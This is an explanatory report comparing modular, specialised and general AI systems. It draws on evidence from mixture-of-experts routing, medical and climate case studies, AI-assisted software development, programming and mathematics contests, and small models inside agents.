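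Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, but these need not specialize in subjects such as law or medicine. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, examined a model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process any given token. They found no clear pattern by subject. Biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific preprints went to much the same experts. The choice of expert followed grammar and layout more closely. For example, the spaces that indent lines of computer code often went to the same expert.

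Part of the reason is that developers usually train these models to use all their experts about equally, because an idle expert wastes memory. If a tenth of the training text is about medicine, an expert that handled only medicine would be idle most of the time. Other designs divide the work more by subject. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) used 64 smaller experts per layer and found that some were much more active on scientific papers or on code. Even so, each set of experts divides the work of only one layer, and a medical answer passes through many layers.

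Specialised parts of a system can also share a good deal of information. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence of a shared workspace inside a language model. The idea comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed that the mind has many specialised processes and a common space where selected information is available to all of them. This arrangement would fit both Fodor's claim that beliefs can draw on everything and the claim that minds are made of parts.

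A workspace would make a part easier to replace, because the new part would have to handle only one format. Twenty parts that communicated in pairs could need as many as 20 × 19 = 380 one-way connections, each with its own format. With a workspace, they would need only 20 connections in and 20 out. However, the workspace would also make a new part's errors available to all the others.

### Finding a part and replacing it

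Even if part of a model is specialised, an engineer may not be able to replace it. If language fails when researchers switch off a group of units, the model needs those units for language. But the test doesn't show what the units receive, what they send on or whether they do other work as well, and an engineer would need to know all three to replace them.

Switching a part off can also mislead us about what it does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they disabled one layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated for some of the loss. An important part could therefore look unimportant, and if it were replaced, the other parts would adjust to what the replacement does.

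The main obstacle is that separately trained networks encode their signals differently. Suppose a layer has ten units. They can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's output, as long as the next layer's connections are reordered to match. Two networks trained separately on the same task will almost certainly use different orders, and their codes usually differ in more complicated ways too. If an engineer moves a layer from one network to the other, the next layer will receive the information it needs on the wrong connections. An adapter can sometimes convert one code into another, as in the robot-control experiments described earlier, but someone has to train it and check what information it loses.

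Removable parts are possible if developers plan for them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets several owners of private data each train an expert separately, alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, developers can combine the experts afterwards without training them together, and users can leave any of them out. The combined model did 41 per cent better on average than the public model alone. Its experts do divide by subject, since each one learned from a different owner's data, and the frozen model provides a stable interface, which ordinary training does not reward.

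## What happens when one part is replaced and the rest stays

Even when engineers can replace a part cleanly, the whole system may improve much less than the part does. People have tried replacing a part in several working systems, including human brains, a national screening programme, climate models and software companies. Simple arithmetic explains some of the results.

### Two limits on the gain

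Amdahl's law, introduced earlier for trading software that waits for human approval, applies to any process whose steps follow one another. Suppose a translator spends ten hours on a contract, three of them on a first draft and seven on research, checking and questions to the client. A program that drafts ten times as fast saves 2.7 hours, which makes the whole job 10 / 7.3 = 1.37 times as fast. Even an instant draft would leave seven hours of work, so faster drafting can never make the job more than 10 / 7 = 1.43 times as fast. Both figures assume that the other steps take as long as before. If the translator needs an extra hour to check the program's draft, the speed-up falls to about 1.2, and an extra 2.7 hours would cancel the time saved.

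Reliability has a similar limit. If a process has five steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time, all five must succeed, and failures are independent, the process succeeds 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 77 per cent of the time. Perfecting one step raises this to 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 81 per cent, so the process still fails almost one time in five. Replacing an unusually weak step helps much more. If one of the five succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, perfecting it would raise the success rate of the process from 49 to 81 per cent.

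Failures are often not independent. The same model may perform several steps and misinterpret the same term in each. If all the failures coincided, the five-step process would succeed 95 per cent of the time, and perfecting one step would achieve nothing, because the other four would still fail on the same cases. If no two coincided, it would succeed 75 per cent of the time, and perfecting one step would raise that to 80. A later step can also correct an earlier one, as ATR's language analyser could by choosing among the speech recogniser's candidates. A new component might make fewer mistakes and still make the whole process worse if the later step can't correct the new kind.

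### A memory prosthesis in patients

The hippocampal prosthesis is the most literal attempt to replace a part of cognition. Ordinary deep brain stimulation typically delivers a standard pattern of pulses. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* explains that the prosthesis instead bases its pattern on the brain's own code, to restore the signal that should have passed between two areas. In the rat experiment described earlier, it bridged a connection that researchers had deliberately damaged.

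Robert Hampson and colleagues reported the first human test in 2018. Each patient saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. The method was much the same as in the rats, with a model fitted to recordings of each patient's own hippocampus. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics* (2026) reports that the eight patients did about 35 per cent better with stimulation. It also reports that high-frequency stimulation that doesn't adjust to the brain's current activity often impairs memory, so the benefit seems to depend on sending the right signal. According to the review, nobody has yet established whether the effect holds for more patients, other brain areas or other tasks.

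A later trial gives some reason for caution. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features and categories* (2024) tested a simpler method that used a fixed pattern, derived from the patient's own recordings, for a particular kind of content. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and image category, improving in roughly 15 per cent and getting worse in roughly 8 per cent. A device that harms some memories while helping others would be hard to use in everyday life, where nobody can choose in advance what a patient will need to remember.

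The human trials were also less like replacement than the rat experiment was. The patients' own hippocampal cells were still firing, so the device added a signal to tissue already producing one. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* (2022) argues that a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output as well as bypass the damage. So far, the trials show that engineers can sometimes improve a working component of human memory through an interface they only partly understand.

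### One radiologist instead of two

Breast screening has a much simpler interface. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each image from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The system therefore replaced the second reader for most women and took on the new job of deciding who needed two. It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

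*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of the two procedures. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer it correctly cleared.

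| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 per cent cut in AusDoc's headline amounts to about 11 fewer cases among some 53,000 women. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the trial does not establish a reduction. The researchers designed it to test whether the new procedure was at most 20 per cent worse, and the result met that standard.

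The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but most of it comes from detecting more cancers at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29 per cent increase in cancers detected. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would never have caused harm, and two years is too short to find out how many.

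In the MASAI trial, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Since one radiologist still read every image, the number of readings could have fallen by at most half, so the procedure achieved most of the possible reduction. MASAI is probably the best evidence that replacing one component can work in a large organisation. However, it had unusual advantages, because the new component received the same images as the old one and the trial could compare outcomes for the whole procedure.

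### Accurate alone, unstable when connected

In a climate model, each component's output affects the input it receives next, whereas the score that software gives one mammogram doesn't change the next mammogram.

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are often 100 kilometres or more across, too large to show individual clouds. One component estimates how the clouds in each box heat and moisten the air. Researchers have trained neural networks to make this estimate using data from finer simulations, which require too much computing power to cover a whole century.

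Such a network can do well on recorded data and then ruin the model. In the recorded test, every input comes from the fine simulation, whatever the network answered a moment earlier. Inside the climate model, its answer changes the temperature and humidity that it receives at the next step. A small error can therefore lead to conditions that were absent from its training data, where its errors are larger. In a simple version of this process, each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by *a*:

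*e*<sub>t+1</sub> = *a e*<sub>t</sub> + ε.

The total error never exceeds 10ε if *a* is 0.9, but it passes 1,100ε within 50 steps if *a* is 1.1. A test on recorded data measures ε but not *a*, so two networks with the same test score can behave very differently once connected to the rest of the system.

In 2018, Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton obtained a stable network for a single column of air by training it on errors that built up over many steps. When they connected such a network to a model of the moving atmosphere in 2019, the simulations crashed within a few days. They found that the network was relying on conditions more than 10 kilometres up, which closely tracked rainfall in the training data. Removing those inputs made the simulations stable, although the average state still drifted slowly.

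Another remedy is to train the component inside the system it will run in. Google researchers and their collaborators did this with NeuralGCM, a model they published in 2024. They trained its learned physics together with a conventional program for the movement of air, on forecasts several days long. Some of the model's simulations stayed stable for decades. This works well for one climate model, but the learned part may not work in another. Joint training has the same disadvantage in self-driving systems.

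### More code than people can review

Software passes through several stages before it reaches users. Developers write code and record related changes together as a *commit*. They then submit a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the product. Eventually someone publishes a *release*. AI tools entered this process mainly at the beginning.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

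| Output | Multiple after adopting all three |
| --- | --- |
| **Lines of code** | 17.3 |
| **Files changed** | 3.9 |
| **Commits** | 2.8 |
| **Pull requests** | 2.5 |
| **Projects worked on** | 1.5 |
| **Releases** | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in several of the largest app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the economists examined. Counting releases may understate the gain, since a team that publishes every month can put more into each release. The figures for app use make it unlikely that larger releases explain the whole gap between commits and releases, though those figures omit software that companies write for themselves.

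The economists explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and the human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ*A*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − θ)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily more code can make up for less human effort. Their results fit a σ of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort. With θ at 0.5, doubling the code would increase the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would increase it by 26 per cent. If σ were 0.5, the formula would have the same form as Amdahl's law, so the estimate of 0.25 implies a tighter limit than that law does. However, the formula assumes that developers who save time on writing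 don't spend any of it on reviewing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the review stage in more detail at one mid-sized software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the earlier level.

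AI accounted for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with co-workers in the same month, and estimated a gain of 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of only 14 to 18 per cent, with weak statistical support, though they may understate a gain that grows with use. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones.

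The company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded mainly by automating review as well. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People left written comments on only 21 per cent, down from 39. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, but that measure misses many defects and any long-term difficulty in maintaining the code.

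This was a favourable setting, with no limit on spending on AI tools. Monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound. The case is even more useful as evidence about substitution, because replacing one component overloaded the next, and the company kept its gain by replacing much of that one too.

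### When the other part is a person

The rest of the host is often a person who receives advice from an AI system and makes the decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, the review covered 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. The paper uses the term *synergy* for a combination that does better than both people alone and AI alone. On average, there was no synergy, and the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

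Two of the experiments they discuss had opposite results. In one, people distinguished real hotel reviews from fake ones with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI system with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. In the other, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI system with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. A likely explanation is that people who knew birds could tell when the AI system's advice was wrong, while people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not, so they rejected good advice and accepted bad.

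The wider results fit this explanation. Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. The kind of task and the relative skill of the person and the AI mattered more than showing people the system's confidence or an explanation of its advice, which researchers had concentrated on.

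All the experiments appeared before August 2023, so the averages may not hold for current models. If the pattern does hold, better AI could make synergy rarer, because people will be the stronger partner in fewer tasks. In MASAI, the new procedure did at least as well as two radiologists. This doesn't contradict the pattern, because the trial had no group in which AI read the images alone and so could not test for synergy.

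### Replacing several steps at once

If checking takes much of the time that AI saves, a firm may do better to replace several neighbouring steps and check only the last. In the mathematical model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a person checks each AI attempt and has the system try again until it succeeds. If a check takes time *t* and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the expected checking time is *t*/*q*. When AI does several steps in a row, *q* is the product of their success probabilities, but *t* is only the time needed to check the last step.

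Their main example has three steps. Treating the times as minutes gives:

| Step | Done by a person | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First** | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| **Second** | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| **Third** | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, with an expected time of 4 / 0.9 = 4.4 minutes. A person does the first two, and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a row, an attempt succeeds only 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 26 per cent of the time, but each attempt needs only a four-minute check, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes. AI does the second step, even though it does it badly, because giving that step to a person would mean stopping to check the first.

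The saving depends on a reliable check. If the person overlooks one faulty result in ten, more than a fifth of the results they accept would be wrong, because nearly three attempts in four are faulty. If AI did only the third step, about 1 per cent of accepted results would be wrong. The model also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, but a system that misunderstands a step may fail in the same way every time.

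Some evidence suggests that firms already replace neighbouring steps together. Using data on the tasks in US occupations and on how people use Anthropic's Claude, Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 steps, longer than expected by chance. With controls for the type of work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did. A language model had ordered the occupational tasks, but business processes ordered by practitioners also showed longer runs than expected by chance, averaging 1.16 steps. These are only associations, and the runs are short. If the theory is right, the runs should lengthen as AI becomes more reliable, and firms would gradually move from replacing single components to replacing whole stretches of work.

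Replacing one step can also improve the steps that people keep. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, analyse jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. For example, a worker might spend two hours on each of five tasks, with quality proportional to time. If a machine takes over one task and does it exactly as well as the worker did, the worker has two and a half hours for each of the other four. The quality of the whole rises by a factor of 1.25<sup>4</sup> = 2.4. Quality seldom rises in proportion to time, so this example exaggerates the gain, but some gain is plausible.

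What happens to the remaining parts depends on where the saved time goes. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, lead author of the MASAI results, as hoping AI will let radiologists concentrate on other clinical tasks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers produced more code, and reviewers had less time for each change.

### People redesign the task

Both limits at the start assumed that the rest of the process stays the same. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold doubt that this is usually true when people think with the help of AI. In *AI Extenders* (2019), they argue that such a tool changes the whole task, and the person's skills with it, rather than simply replacing part of the person's reasoning.

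Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish three ways of using the same translation program. Someone who gives it a novel and takes back the result has handed the job over. Someone who studies its output learns better ways to translate and may eventually manage without it. Someone who works with it every day learns where it fails, decides which passages to give it and corrects sentences that make no sense. They call the program a *cognitive extender* in this third case, and expect a person with a little knowledge of both languages to translate much better this way than the person or the program could alone. The experiments on human–AI combinations suggest that this is too optimistic as a general rule, though few last long enough for people to learn a tool's weaknesses.

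Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that firms may regroup tasks into different jobs even if AI replaces no step and only reduces how much context is lost when work passes between people. For example, if software gave a second lawyer a good account of a case, a firm could split work that one lawyer used to do from start to finish.

These changes make the effect of a single component hard to measure. When a company adopts a drafting program, retrains its staff and reorganises its review process, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all three changes. He and colleagues acknowledge this and count the new review process as part of the effect of adopting AI. Their estimate is useful to a company planning a similar change, but it can't be used to predict what the same tools would do if the review process stayed the same.

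Removing the component would show how much the host has changed. By definition, a cognitive extender's benefit disappears when it is taken away, but Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow that the person may lose more than the tool had added. For example, an interpreter who has spent a year reading numbers off a screen may remember spoken numbers less well than before. If the agency then switched the screen off, its service would be worse than it was before the screen was introduced.

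## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

Anyone who uses AI for one step of a task has to choose between a system made for that step and a general-purpose one. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the specialised system to do the job better, while Ngo expects general systems to overtake it. Contests, scientific problems and household devices have provided tests, but few of these tests are fair to both kinds of system.

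### What a fair comparison needs

The specialised and general systems should attempt the same problems, under the same rules and at about the same date. AI improves so quickly that a test of last year's specialised system against this year's general one mostly measures a year of progress in AI. Readers need to know how much computing each system used and what it cost, because a system that makes 10,000 attempts can beat a better one that makes ten. Developers should also disclose how much of each system they built for the task, because a company may call a model general after training it for months on the kind of problem in the test.

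Equal budgets matter to the theory as well. Leitão Filho and colleagues conjecture that

*R* × *C* ≤ *f*(*B*),

where *R* is a system's reliability within a domain, *C* is the range of domains it covers and *B* is its computing budget. If they are right, a specialist wins at any given budget. But real budgets differ enormously. Their beam-analysis model has 37.5 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 4,700 times as many in 2020. Specialists could therefore make better use of each unit of computing and still lose to general models that have far more of it.

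Every comparison of specialised and general systems below falls short on at least one of these points, most often the date.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives school students six problems worth 100 points each and allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system the company built for the 2024 contest to a later general model.

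The contest system, o1-ioi, started as the general reasoning model o1. OpenAI gave it extra training on hard programming problems and designed a contest strategy for it. Software split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each one. The model also wrote test inputs, and the software grouped programs that gave identical outputs. The software then ranked the groups using a scoring formula tuned on earlier contests and selected which programs to submit.

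This system scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field. Choosing 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model had evidently written many good programs that the selection strategy missed.

The later model, o3, received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 candidate solutions. OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, and they scored 396. In training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and compare its answers with those of a faster one, which partly replaced the hand-built checks. Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show how much each step contributed.

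| System | Codeforces rating |
| --- | --- |
| **o1** | 1,673 |
| **o1-ioi with extra training only** | 1,807 |
| **o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests** | 2,092 |
| **o1-ioi with the full strategy** | 2,214 |
| **o3** | 2,724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's score, and o3 scored another 510 points higher without the hand-built strategy. However, o3 was newer and had much more training, and OpenAI tested it on the IOI problems after the contest. The study doesn't report how o3 would have done with the strategy. It shows that a new general model can make an older specialised one obsolete, but not that specialisation had stopped helping.

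A specialised system's lead over general models lasts roughly *g*/*r*, where *g* is the performance gain from specialisation and *r* is the rate at which general models improve. If specialisation adds 10 points and general models gain 2 points a month, the lead lasts five months. A specialised system that takes six months to build would already be behind when it was finished, unless its developers could move their work to a newer model.

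Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised two newer models from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They trained the models on solutions to 22,000 contest problems and added a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, software submits ten dissimilar ones, and the scores guide the next round.

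Their system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems while the contest was under way, and the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 graphics processors, far more computing power than the contestants had. For this run, the team also made competition-specific changes, such as having the system write 1,000 programs in the last round. The standard procedure averaged 521.7 in five later runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score is within that range, so one run can't show that the changes helped.

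The paper also comes closer than OpenAI's to comparing specialised and general models at the same date. The team tested all its models on single attempts at IOI 2025 problems. Contest training raised the smaller Nemotron model's score from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent of the available points, above the 45.5 per cent scored by an untuned related model with 18 times as many parameters. But GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, scored 66.0 per cent, and even a large Nemotron model trained on GLM-5.2's own solutions reached only 59.4 per cent. GLM-5.2's developers may have trained it on contest problems too, and the paper gives GenCorrect results only for the Nemotron models. Specialisation clearly improved each model it was applied to, but using a better general model gave higher scores.

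### Olympiad mathematics and ARC-AGI-2

Mathematics followed a similar course. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two purpose-built systems that together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind adapted its general model, Gemini, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal language. AlphaProof searched for proofs of these problems and trained on each proof that passed the check, which helped it solve harder ones. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by rule. On the contest's geometry problem, it proposed an extra point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and solved the problem within 19 seconds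 of receiving it in formal language.

People first had to translate the contest problems by hand. The systems then took up to three days to solve some of them, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems did not solve either of the combinatorics problems.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once, scored 35. Luong and Lockhart report that it worked from the official problem statements in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit (*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). According to the software developer Simon Willison, it had no tools or internet access.

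The two scores are not directly comparable, since each year has new problems. The change in working method is better evidence of progress, because the later model needed neither a translator nor three days. However, Luong and Lockhart report that this general model was given extra training on theorem-proving data, access to a selected collection of good solutions, and instructions containing hints about olympiad problems. They don't say how much computing it used. Olympiad officials confirmed the answers but did not examine the system.

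The specialised approach also kept the advantage that a computer can check AlphaProof's proofs, whereas expert markers had to read Gemini's. Google DeepMind has continued to develop its formal systems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which describes AlphaProof's method, appeared in *Nature* after the general model had won gold.

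Specialised systems held their lead for the shortest time on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In February 2026, a search system that Johan Land had built for the puzzles scored 72.9 per cent. Nine days later, Google reported 84.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, listed costs of about $39 a puzzle for Land's system and $14 for Google's.

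Land had built his system around GPT-5.2, so both systems relied heavily on a general model. Gemini may also have been trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize had noticed that an earlier Gemini 3 model mentioned the puzzles' standard colours in its reasoning although the prompt contained only numbers, which suggests that such puzzles were common in that model's training data.

These cases fit Sutton's bitter lesson fairly well, since learned methods replaced strategies that people had designed. But o1-ioi and Land's system were adaptations of general models, and AlphaProof depended on one for its training problems. Their defeat is therefore weak evidence about specialised systems developed without a general model.

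### Proteins, chess and weather

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It looks up related sequences from other species, because positions that tend to change together across these sequences are often in contact in the folded protein. Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold 2 as the prime example of specialisation, but they cite no test of a general-purpose model on the same proteins. In its best-known victory, at a 2020 prediction contest, AlphaFold 2 beat other specialised methods.

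Its successor, AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It did better than narrower tools that handled only drug binding or only nucleic acids, probably because the same physical forces are at work in all these cases. It is still a specialised system, because it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

Chess offers a more direct comparison. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for general-purpose language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen estimated o3's playing strength at a rating of about 1,200. Rating lists for chess programs put Stockfish, a leading specialist, above 3,500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

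1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

points per game. With *D* = 2,300, that is fewer than two points in a million games. The ratings come from different groups of players, so the figure is only rough, and newer language models may play much better. But even a gain of 1,000 points would leave them expecting less than one point in a thousand games.

The transformer, the type of network behind language models, can play chess well when it is trained to do so. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers trained one on ten million chess games with moves scored by Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, without searching ahead. It had only 270 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model, but it was trained only on chess.

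Comparisons in weather forecasting have mostly been between two kinds of specialised system, learned models and physics simulations. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on about 40 years of reconstructed weather data. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the step with its own output. It was more accurate than the leading European physics simulation on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and it made a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The result favours learning over hand-written physics, as Sutton would expect. The comparison did not include a general-purpose model, so it doesn't show whether GraphCast would outperform one.

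GraphCast's description of the atmosphere at a single moment would be hard to enter into a language model. It has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or some 236 million numbers. A language model that could read a million tokens at once would have room for less than half a per cent of them.

### One system calling the other

A general model can match a specialist by using it. A chatbot that sent every chess position to Stockfish would play as well as Stockfish, but supporters of specialists could fairly say that Stockfish had played the game. Goldfeder and colleagues expect people to combine specialists in this way where necessary, but want engineers to design the coordination.

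How much the general model contributes depends on the request. In chess, a few lines of ordinary code could pass on the moves as well as the general model does. When a farmer asks whether to spray tomorrow, the system has to find out which crop and chemical the farmer means, look up the wind limit and use the forecast to work out when the wind will be below it. To measure each part's contribution, a researcher could test the general model alone, the specialist with a simple script, and the two together. If only the combination did well, the result would support neither side's claim that its kind of system is enough alone.

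A specialised system can also direct a general one. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes customer-support agents in which a controller, computed in advance, makes the recurring decisions and calls a language model for the rest. On tasks with types of fault that were missing from the training tasks, one version succeeded in 97.8 per cent of 180 attempts and called the language model 0.97 times per conversation. Anthropic's Opus model, working alone, succeeded in all 41 attempts but needed 16.3 calls per conversation. A system with a true success rate of about 93 per cent could also succeed 41 times out of 41, so the experiment can't show which was more reliable, but the difference in calls is too large to be due to chance.

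The saving came from running the decisions as a program. A language model given the same solved policy as text still made 18 to 23 calls per conversation. On another set of tasks, however, customers sent slightly more messages with the controller, an average of 31.5 compared with 28.2 with Opus alone, because the controller asked for one check at a time.

### Small models inside agents

The argument for replacing general models inside agents is mainly about money. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent uses only a few of its large model's abilities. The agent may call the model thousands of times to sort requests or fill in the same form. They argue that a small model could handle most such calls. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device and serve one user quickly, which in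 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. It also proposes using an agent's calls to a large model as training data for small models that would take over some of those calls. Developers would record the calls, remove private information, group similar calls and train a small model on each group, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples should be enough. Difficult or unusual calls would still go to the large model.

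The researchers estimated the share of calls they could replace in three open-source agents: 60 per cent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40 per cent for Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70 per cent for Cradle, which operates programs through the screen. They listed the kinds of call each agent makes and judged which were simple enough to replace. They report no runs in which they replaced a model, so the percentages are informed guesses. They also accept that a large shared model might still be cheaper in some cases, because its operator can keep the hardware busy.

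In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a home-automation agent already in use. They identified five places where the agent calls a language model and ran nine models on 280 cases. The table gives accuracy for the best all-round local model and two models that Anthropic hosts.

| Job | Gemma 4 26B, local | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
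| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Identify the kind of request** | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| **Classify a home-management request** | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| **Choose devices and commands** | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| **Plan an automation** | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| **Write code** | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

The local model was reliably worse than both hosted models only at writing code. When choosing devices, it differed from Sonnet 5 in five of 116 cases, and Sonnet 5 was right in all five. If the two models were equally good, the probability that all five disagreements would favour the same model would be 2 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 6 per cent. This is above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent, so the researchers can't rule out chance, but they acknowledge that the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

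An average score can also hide a dangerous model. When people asked for a device that the building did not have, one small model operated something anyway in 87 per cent of cases. Another returned an empty answer to every request to control a device, so it passed all 39 tests in which doing nothing was right without distinguishing them from the others.

The team then ran the live system with different combinations of models. Using Sonnet 5 only for planning and code gave 39 successes in 43 cases, the same as using it for everything, at 28 per cent of the cost. Using local models throughout gave 35. These totals exclude three cases affected by software problems outside the models. With those included, using Sonnet 5 for everything gave 40 successes out of 46, and using it only for planning and code gave 39. One person, who knew which system was running, judged the results. Most of the saving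 came from no longer using Sonnet 5 to choose devices. That job accounted for 81 per cent of the hosted cost in the offline test because every request included a list of everything in the building. Belcak and colleagues' estimate of the share of calls that a small model can handle may therefore be a poor guide to the money saved.

The experiment supports only part of their case. The best local model has 26 billion parameters, though it uses only about 4 billion at a time, and it ran on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary consumer device has. Models under 10 billion parameters did worse overall. Nvidia, whose researchers wrote the original argument, also provided the test hardware. More importantly, the local models were general-purpose too. A small model becomes a specialist only if someone trains it for the job, so the study compares small models with large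 ones rather than specialised models with general ones.

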